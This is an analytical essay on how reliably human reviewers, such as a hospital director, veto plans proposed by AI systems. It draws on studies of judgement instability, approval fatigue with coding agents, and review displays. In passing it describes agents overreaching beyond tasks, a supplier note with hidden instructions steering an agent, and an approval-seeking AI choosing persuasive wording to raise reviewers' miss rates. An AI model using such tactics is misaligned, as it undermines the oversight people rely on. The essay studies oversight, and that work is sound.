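In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

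Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. Someone who always takes "safe" to mean "no extra deaths" and someone who always takes it to mean "no lawsuits" could both pass all four, even though they are answering different questions. The students whose social security numbers influenced their wine prices would also have done well on the fourth test, since they priced the rare bottle above the average one.

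Inconsistency can also change a group's overall verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms flipped the majority judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If inconsistent answers were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages.

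There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the headline figure may be the sum of two separate counts. In simulations with panels of five people, 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms (about 11%) changed their majority label when only the more consistent half judged, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Together that makes 28, or nearly 19%. Second, removing half the people at random would also change some labels, especially where opinion is evenly divided.

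The second is how the researchers measured consistency. For this analysis, they took each person's ratings of different requests on one theme, such as harm to children, and compared their spread with that of a random set of the same person's ratings. They did not use repeated questions. By this measure, someone who rates every request on the theme 100 looks more consistent than someone who rates the mild ones 40 and the severe ones 100, although the second person may be judging more carefully. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

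A hospital would have to test reviewers to find consistent ones, because age, education, politics and personality barely predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. That is a small burden for someone who rates 2,000 chatbot replies, but a director who reviews five large plans a year would need to practise on old or invented ones.

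### Standards that form while people look

People also work out what they want by looking at examples. Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this in a 2024 study of nine practitioners using a tool to check the outputs of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift. Some people added a criterion when they saw a kind of fault they had not imagined, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the model usually produced.

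A strong reason to show people concrete outcomes is that they may add criteria they hadn't thought of. A director asked for requirements in advance might not think to protect patients who live alone, but might add that requirement after reading that one of them had collapsed at home with nobody to hear the sensor's alarm.

Reinterpreting criteria is more worrying, because the planner's usual output can become the standard for judging its plans. Suppose the director starts with the rule that no plan may lower the quality of care on the wards. The AI then proposes ten plans, each cutting a few hours of nursing with no visible effect. By the tenth, the director may take the rule to forbid only a noticeable drop, even though no single approval was careless and the AI described each plan accurately. A system that treats those approvals as evidence of the director's values would learn the looser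 rule.

If the first examples shape the standard, someone other than the planning AI should choose them. The hospital could have the director grade a varied set of past and invented plans, write down the criteria that emerge, and then grade the first few plans again. A second director would grade the same plans in a different order. Any differences in their criteria that came only from the order would show the hospital which points to discuss before a real proposal arrives. The director should still be able to add a criterion later, but would have to record the change and apply it to plans already approved.

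### Governing how preferences form

If asking people about an outcome helps to create their preference, an AI cannot avoid influencing it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) therefore proposes governing how preferences form over time instead of only satisfying the ones people express. In its model, the AI changes a person's preferences and beliefs as well as the outside world. The paper distinguishes the AI's action, such as proposing the wrist sensors, from the structure of the interaction, such as the order in which the director sees the figures. Designers and institutions set the structure, so they share responsibility for its effects.

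The AI would then pursue its best estimate of people's well-being, but only in ways that respect certain limits. One is inner coherence, which restricts how far the AI may set a person's immediate wants, practical goals and deeper values against each other. The model adds up the conflict over time and requires

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε.

Here D is the amount of conflict in each period, γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most total conflict the designers will allow. Suppose a series of plans creates a conflict of 0.3 every month between the director's waiting-time target and a commitment to patient safety. With γ at 1, the total after a year is 3.6, so a limit of 2 would rule the series out. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure D yet.

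A further limit is reflective endorsement, which means that at the end of the process, the person should not wish the AI had taken another readily available course of action. Like any later judgment, this is a weak check because the AI may have changed the preferences by which the person judges. Reflective endorsement offers little protection without the proposal's other safeguards, which limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs accurate.

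A stricter rule does not rely on the final preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe work by Carroll and colleagues, who considered allowing a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but few other options may pass in practice. The director might come to have preferences by which sending patients home with a sensor is worse than doing nothing, so the rule would block the plan even if it saved lives.

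Medicine has faced a milder form of this difficulty. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who pointed out that a doctor who explains the options may help create the patient's preference, not just inform it. MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously, without dominating the patient, and thought it would take a longer and more interactive conversation than usual. For the wrist-sensor plan, such a conversation could mean letting the director question patients, nurses and opponents of the plan before giving a verdict, and recording which of them changed the director's mind.

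## Is it enough that people recognise a bad outcome?

The best defence of plan approval is that a veto only requires people to reliably reject clearly unacceptable plans, not to rank all plans consistently. A director with no settled view of the wrist sensors would still refuse a plan that shortened the queue by locking the emergency department's doors, however it was worded.

Most experiments on inconsistent judgement don't refute this defence, because they use options that are nearly tied. The likely bet and the long shot differed by one cent in average payoff, and the two disease programmes had the same expected number of deaths. A small influence that can change a choice between nearly equal options may not change a choice between a decent plan and a terrible one.

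Suppose the director scores each plan from 0 to 100 and approves anything above 50, and that wording, order and mood shift the score at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The director would then approve a plan that deserves 45 about 31% of the time, one that deserves 30 about 2% of the time, and one that deserves 10 about three times in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and the low approval rate for very bad plans depends on those plans looking very bad to the director.

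### Steadier verdicts on clear cases

People seem to give bad news extra weight. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on relationships, learning and other topics. They concluded that people process bad information more thoroughly than good, and that bad impressions form faster and are harder to overturn, with hardly any exceptions. This should help a director notice three extra deaths on a page full of savings. It helps less if the page gives only a 98.9% survival rate, which does not read as bad news. Giving bad news extra weight also doesn't make verdicts consistent, and it could lead the director to reject good plans over small harms.

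Researchers can measure consistency by asking people the same moral question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which somebody could cause one death to save several others. Participants rated each action from 1 (the person definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated it again about a week later. On average, 49% of ratings changed and 14% moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

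| Act that kills one person and saves others | Changed rating | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon cuts a patient's artery to use the organs | 30% | 8% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car | 48% | 10% |
| Smothering a baby whose crying would attract soldiers | 51% | 12% |
| Killing a fellow hostage so that a guard frees the rest | 55% | 16% |
| Making noises that draw a shark towards one swimmer | 55% | 16% |
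| Diverting poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 56% | 20% |

Judgements of the surgeon's case were the steadiest, with 8% of people changing sides. It is probably also the act that people condemn most, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong don't report average ratings. If everyone opposed the act, and each answer had an independent chance p of being wrong, the share who changed sides would be 2p(1 − p), so p would have to be about 4%. That error rate is low for an online survey, though one might expect fewer errors on whether a surgeon should kill a patient for organs. The people who changed sides moved by an average of 4.6 points out of a possible 6, so they were not hesitating near the midpoint.

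Few of the changes seem to have come from careful thought. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about 19% of the changes between the first two sessions. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had already changed sides on a dilemma were more likely to change again. Rehren's earlier paper, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two moral questionnaires.

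The clearest figures come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 82 people to choose repeatedly which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in each session. People gave their own usual answer 99.0–99.6% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 85.8–87.9% of the time on three controversial pairs.

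After each choice, people saw a window where they could confirm which patient they were about to give the kidney to, or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs, where more than 12% of their answers differed from their usual one. An "Are you sure?" button would probably add little to a director's veto.

A larger study suggests that cases are clear when they involve few trade-offs. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated kidney cases 6–20% of the time on average. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient. Some of the steadiest participants also relied increasingly on the fact they cared about most. The researchers could not tell whether these people were tired or had worked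 out what they valued. A director might likewise become more consistent by considering only waiting times.

These results support the defence only indirectly. The easy kidney cases were easy because one patient had the better claim in almost every respect. Nobody had to reject an outcome for being terrible. A bad plan from a capable AI would probably have large benefits as well as a serious fault. If so, it would resemble the harder cases, on which people were less consistent.

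### Do different people reject the same things?

A veto should also not depend on who the director is. The strongest evidence of agreement concerns crime. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment the offender deserved. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) reports the agreement as Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.95 for the crimes, compared with 0.52 for readers of a travel magazine who ranked eight destinations and 0.095 for economists who ranked the top 20 journals in their field. The journals were a harder test, because the top 20 are presumably close in quality. This fits the idea that people agree about large differences and disagree about small ones.

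Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) set out the limits of this agreement in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, a reply to critics. It covers theft and violence but breaks down for drunk driving, drug offences, date rape and prostitution. The researchers had also written the 24 descriptions using only principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as that injuring a person is worse than damaging property. They would expect less agreement if a thief took the ashes of the car owner's father instead of a clock radio. The critics, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman, objected that this method leaves out the contested aspects of even the core crimes.

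A bigger problem for plan approval is that people agreed on how to rank the crimes but not on how much punishment each deserved. A veto requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable plans, not a ranking. Two directors could rank ten plans identically, yet one could reject seven while the other rejected only three.

Ratings of individual requests are closer to a veto. For the *PluriHarms* dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write requests to an AI at 11 levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (unambiguously harmful), and chose 150 of them for people to rate. The raters disagreed most about requests at levels 0.4 to 0.8, such as one about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

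This is some evidence that people agree more about extreme harms, but it includes very few extreme cases. The researchers wanted borderline requests, so they aimed for only 2% at level 0.9 and 1% at level 1, or four or five requests in all. Ratings close to 100 also have less room to differ. And if disagreement is still high at 0.8, people disagree about some requests that a safety veto ought to stop.

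None of these studies tested the defence directly. A direct test would show people accurate forecasts of outcomes ranging from mild to catastrophic, one at a time and in several wordings, and measure how often people rejected each. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that their dilemmas all involved death, so they can't say how stable judgements of lesser harms are.

### Harms that do not look bad enough

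A person can recognise locked doors without a comparison because they are either present or absent. Harms of degree, such as the 0.8 extra infections per 1,000 bed-days, are harder to judge that way, so even a clearly unacceptable plan can get an unsteady verdict. If a plan deserves a score of 10 but the director scores it around 45, then with the same random shifts as before, they would approve it 31% of the time instead of three times in 100,000.

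People's judgments depend on the type of harm as well as the amount. Li and colleagues found that, after allowing for other features of the request, people rated requests as more harmful when they involved child harm, self-harm or crime, and less harmful when they involved psychological or social harm. People seem to respond most to immediate, tangible danger. A director with the same tendency would notice a fire risk on the wards sooner than a plan that gradually wore down the staff's trust in each other.

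Slow harms are even harder to judge, because no single year's change looks alarming. Suppose a plan gives junior nurses 3% less supervised practice each year than the year before. After ten years they would get 26% less (1 − 0.97¹⁰). An accurate forecast can include that figure, but the director would still have to know whether a hospital can run safely when its junior nurses get about three-quarters as much practice.

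Technical language can keep people from recognising even a severe and immediate danger. This apparently happened to the PluriHarms rater who scored the two reactor requests so differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined four pairs of similar requests, judging one request in each pair to be more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the milder request more than 15 points higher than the worse one.

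A veto doesn't protect against missed benefits. If one plan would save two lives a year and another at the same cost would save ten, nothing in the first plan's forecast looks bad, so the director has no reason to reject it. Rejecting a plan also leaves the hospital as it is, and patients may be dying because of how it runs now. A director who looks only for harm in the AI's proposals could reject one after another without ever counting those deaths.

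### One bad plan in 900

How good a veto has to be depends on how often it faces a bad plan. Let b be the base rate, the share of proposed plans that are bad. Let m be the miss rate, the share of bad plans that the reviewer approves, and f the false rejection rate, the share of good plans that the reviewer rejects. The bad share of approved plans is then

bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

If 1% of 100,000 plans are bad, a reviewer who misses 10% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones will approve 100 of the 1,000 bad plans and 89,100 of the 99,000 good ones. About 0.11% of the approved plans will be bad, or roughly one in 900, compared with one in 100 without review.

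| Base rate b | Miss rate m | False rejection rate f | Approved plans per bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 892 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 82 |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 179 |
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 496 |

Most of the safety in the first row comes from the AI proposing few bad plans. If it proposed ten times as many, about one in 82 of the plans the same careful reviewer approved would be bad. Strictness alone does not help. The reviewer in the last row rejects half of the good plans but no more of the bad ones than before, so a larger share of the approved plans is bad.

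The reviewer in the first row also rejects 9,900 good plans and only 900 bad ones, so 92% of the rejections are mistakes. A director who later learned how those plans would have turned out might reasonably conclude that they had been too cautious and start approving more.

Whether one bad plan in 900 is tolerable depends on how much damage it does. Compared with approving everything, the review blocks 900 bad plans and 9,900 good ones, so it is worth having if the average bad plan does more than 11 times as much harm as the average good plan does good. The reviewer still approves one bad plan for every 891 good ones. If a bad plan does more than 891 times as much harm as a good plan does good, the hospital would be better off approving nothing. A new staff rota would be well below that limit, because the hospital can withdraw it within weeks, but a plan that could destroy the region's only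 blood supply might be far above it.

When a single bad plan would be a disaster, the chance of approving even one matters more than the share of bad plans. At these rates, a director who reviews five plans a year for ten years has about a 5% chance of approving at least one bad plan, and a health service that reviews 10,000 plans should expect to approve ten bad ones. If the base rate stayed at 1%, the service would need a miss rate of about 0.01% to keep its chance of approving any bad plan below 1%. Even on the easiest kidney pair, people departed from their own usual answer 0.4% of the time, which is 40 times that miss rate.

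The formula also treats the miss rate as fixed, but an AI that seeks approval can raise it by choosing the most persuasive of many accurate descriptions. If that doubled the miss rate to 20%, about one in 450 approved plans would be bad.

### Would more reviewers help?

The obvious way to lower the miss rate is to ask more people, and how well that works depends on the kind of error they make. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements, and noise is how much they scatter around their own average, measured as a standard deviation. The two add up in a simple way:

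mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a plan deserves a harm score of 70 out of 100, and four reviewers give it 50, 60, 60 and 70. The scores average 60, so the bias is −10 and its square is 100. The scores differ from their average by −10, 0, 0 and 10, so the squared noise is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50. The errors are −20, −10, −10 and 0, and the average of their squares is 150, which equals the squared bias plus the squared noise.

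If a hospital averages the scores of n independent reviewers, the squared noise falls to 50/n, but the squared bias stays at 100. With ten reviewers, the expected squared error falls from 150 to 105, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 100.

Noise and bias can also occur together, as they seemed to in PluriHarms, where less consistent raters were more lenient. If that pattern is real, adding more of these raters to a panel would pull its verdict towards approval rather than balance out their mistakes.

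Yes-or-no verdicts work similarly. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of bad plans, their misses are independent, and any one of them can veto a plan. All three would then miss only 0.1% of bad plans. Now suppose 8% of bad plans look fine to everyone, perhaps because all the reviewers read the same summary or because none of them can judge an infection rate. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but only 2 percentage points of that come from individual mistakes.

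| Reviewers | Miss rate if all misses are independent | Miss rate if 8% of bad plans fool everyone | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.00% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8.00% | 41% |

No panel of any size can get the miss rate below 8%. The last column assumes that reviewers reject good plans independently of each other, so each added reviewer with a veto makes the hospital lose more good plans. With three reviewers and a base rate of 1%, about one approved plan in 72,000 would be bad if all misses were independent. With the shared misses, it would be one in 903, hardly better than the one in 892 with a single director. The hospital would also lose 27% of its good plans instead of 10%.

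A majority vote would reject fewer good plans. With three reviewers whose errors are independent, it would reject 2.8% of good plans and approve 2.8% of bad ones. It would not catch the 8% of bad plans that fool everyone.

So the hospital should choose reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes. A second manager who reads the same summary adds little. An infection specialist who sees the raw figures, or a nurse who has worked under a similar plan, may notice things the director cannot. The reviewers should write down their verdicts before discussing the plan, because discussion can spread one person's mistake to the others.

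The hospital can also test whether its reviewers miss the same bad plans. It could mix 100 plans it knows are bad into the proposals and count how many get past both of two reviewers. If each reviewer misses ten and their misses are independent, about one plan should get past both. If eight do, the reviewers are mostly missing the same plans. But the test can include only plans that somebody has recognised as bad. It will leave out bad plans that look fine to everyone, including the people who write the test, and the hospital may discover that those plans are bad only after carrying them out.

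## How well do people review the plans of AI agents today?

The hospital's 10% miss rate was an assumption, but researchers can now measure real miss rates because many people work with AI agents that ask for approval before they act. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on the user's computer. These agents ask for approval either through a permission prompt, which covers a single action such as deleting a folder, or through a plan, which describes a whole piece of work before the agent starts it.

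A reviewer may approve a bad plan because they didn't look at it properly or didn't understand what it would do. Even a reviewer who understands the plan may judge it inconsistently, and might have given a different verdict on another day or if the plan had been described differently. The experiments on framing and preference reversals are about inconsistent judgement, whereas studies of AI agents mostly measure whether people look at the plan and whether they understand it.

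### One dangerous command

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

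The command was clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, so most of them probably did not look at it, though nobody checked whether they had understood it. They also had little to lose in a test environment, and would presumably have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But low stakes do not explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

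Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the automatic check that it compared with people. It published the figures to explain why it was making that check the default. The check is a classifier, a program that reads each command and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers would have added little to the classifier. According to the published counts, the classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and testers rejected only 6 of those (5%). They rejected 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Requiring approval from both would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The problem of shared misses appears again here, between people and software.

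In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. They may read plans more carefully, but these rates don't show how accurately they judge either one. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. People also reject plans for reasons other than danger, for instance because reading one gives them a better idea. Someone who rejected plans at random could have the same 39% rejection rate and would still approve about 61% of the bad ones.

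Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. A language model graded the harm. Users chose between manual approval and the automatic check, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves.

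### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for a setting that lets an agent do anything without asking.) In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. Some cases involved both. Many users had accepted the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of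 prompts per session.

A long run of approvals is poor evidence that someone trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. An AI that learned a hospital director's values from fifty quick approvals might be relying mostly on plans the director had approved without thinking.

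The one experiment that compared asking users less often, the obvious remedy, with having them approve every action had a discouraging result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second relied on a language model to review them. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

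The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But the group with rules blocked a smaller share of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points below people who reviewed everything and 14.5 points below the language model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 themselves, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

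If fatigue were the only cause, we would expect the opposite, since this group answered fewer prompts. The three systems differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable, because any action outside the assigned task counted as overreach, and a user who asked for a flight might be glad of an offer to book a hotel too. Yan concludes only that people who choose "ask" have not settled anything in advance. If a director decides beforehand that no plan may close the night clinic, they don't have to be alert on the day such a plan arrives, as they would if they had only asked to see every plan that affects the clinic.

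### Showing what an action would lead to

Paying attention doesn't help reviewers if the screen leaves out the important fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt asking for approval to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing outcome presentation directly. In one example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a report. Later the agent asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

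The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four displays, with 20 people each. Everyone decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rule. These were the results:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
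| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| The user's rule and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last display showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The reviewers had to work out for themselves that this broke the rule.

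Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence reduced bad approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have made no difference. It did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the two fullest displays.

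These results support showing people outcomes, since the fullest display more than halved approval of bad requests compared with the shortest. But people still approved almost a quarter of the bad requests when the rule and an accurate account of the consequence were on the same screen. They also had an easier job than the hospital director. Half of the requests were bad, which gave reviewers a reason to stay alert, and they only had to compare each action with a written rule, while the director has no rule for how many minutes of waiting would justify an extra death.

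### Plans that look reasonable

People's reviews of a whole plan seem to depend heavily on whether it looks sensible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. The assistant wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time. The researchers chose three tasks with good plans and three with flawed ones. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. All said whether they trusted each plan to give the right result.

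The reported rates imply that, among people who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the good plans on average and about 87% trusted the flawed ones. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate overall.

This comparison makes people look somewhat worse than they were, because a plan counted as flawed if it scored below 5 out of 5. One such plan, for paying a credit card bill, scored 3 but still worked 78% of the time when the assistant carried it out alone. Trust was clearly misplaced in the currency task, where the user wanted two exchanges but the plan put both into one step and the assistant carried out only one. That plan never succeeded without editing, yet at least 80% of the people who could only read it trusted it.

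Letting people edit the currency plan raised the success rate from zero to 10–13%. But in the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing lowered it from 89–95% to 75–82%. Correcting the assistant while it worked helped most with a trip to Japan, where success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. The assistant had often picked an unsuitable itinerary for that task. It used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. A reviewer who felt obliged to change something could still make a newer agent's good plan worse.

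*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who trusted an agent's wrong answer often said they did so because its approach was sensible. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that searches the web and records each step. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six, it had estimated a child's price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

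The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so these figures do not prove that the checklist was better. They fit the idea that people should judge what a plan achieves, since the flowchart drew attention to how the agent had worked.

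In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the agent's full record and compared this new display with the old one. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77.1%). When they spotted an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. But when they missed an error, their average confidence in their verdict was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, so these differences are uncertain, and the effect on accuracy could easily be zero.

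The new display also repeated the agent's mistakes. Its checklist showed a green tick for any requirement the agent had wrongly counted as met. An accurate forecast would not contain false ticks, so the plan approval described here might remove some of the misplaced confidence. Participants sometimes skipped evidence and sometimes saw it without realising what was wrong, and the studies measured these two failures together.

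Experienced developers rely on similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before starting an agent, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that developers in these interviews also treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. An accurate forecast would make the second shortcut safe, but the developer would still have to judge whether the result was acceptable.

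### Looking in the wrong place

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), a study of programmers, shows most clearly where reviews fail. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with code written by a coding agent. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which those checks did not reveal, in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

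Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced what people had done in each case, which shows where the other 43 reviews failed:

| How the review failed | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The person checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The person tested a particular risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
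| The person produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would probably not have revealed this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero.

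People did only the minimum in just six of the misses. In another 28, they made an effort but did not test for the actual fault. Similarly, a director could spend a day checking a plan's cost figures and never ask who would cover the wards at night. Making an effort may even reassure people. In 79% of the missed cases, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though the fix itself also takes time. Skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that the hospital should choose reviewers who know how wards work, even if they have hardly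 used AI.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every group got the feedback. A hospital could still copy the idea cheaply by planting bad plans and showing reviewers which ones they had approved.

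### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts that followed from them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

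Before giving a final opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors.

People who had looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who had answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The assumptions group also gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results. However, when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, that group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control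 group's. The two analyses conflict, so the experiment gives no firm reason to use either exercise.

Interviews with 12 other people were more encouraging. Both exercises led them to examine steps they had skipped and return to the source material, though this did not reliably help people find errors. In the main experiment, participants rated the two exercises together as most helpful, but the combination did not significantly improve accuracy.

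Most misses in the programming study followed general checks, so a question about a specific risk might work better. "Does the total fall when a customer gets a refund?" is more useful than "Have you checked the code?" For the hospital, the question might be "How many nurses will each ward have at three in the morning?" But somebody has to think of the risk first, and the plans that most need checking may have faults nobody has thought of.

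Mitchell and colleagues recommend changing the reviewer's job as well as the interface, by rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep practising the skills they are supposed to check. They base these recommendations on earlier research on automation and do not test them on reviewers of AI plans.

### Does a reliable AI make people stop checking?

Arbital's "Valley of Dangerous Complacency" in effect predicts that people will stop checking an AI that is nearly always right. The page contrasts an AI that is right 99% of the time with one that is right 99.999999% of the time. For a user who answers 50 prompts a day, the first would make an error every two days, and the second about once in 5,500 years. An AI between these two can still need checking even though its errors are too rare to keep people alert.

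Consistent with this prediction, Anthropic's testers rejected the dangerous command less often after a long run of ordinary prompts. The programming study may show a similar effect. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 cases came from six people, and the groups differed in more than the order of the tasks.

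Mitchell and colleagues connect such results to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. This loss of practice would make reviewers worse over months or years, whereas the testers' decline happened within one session.

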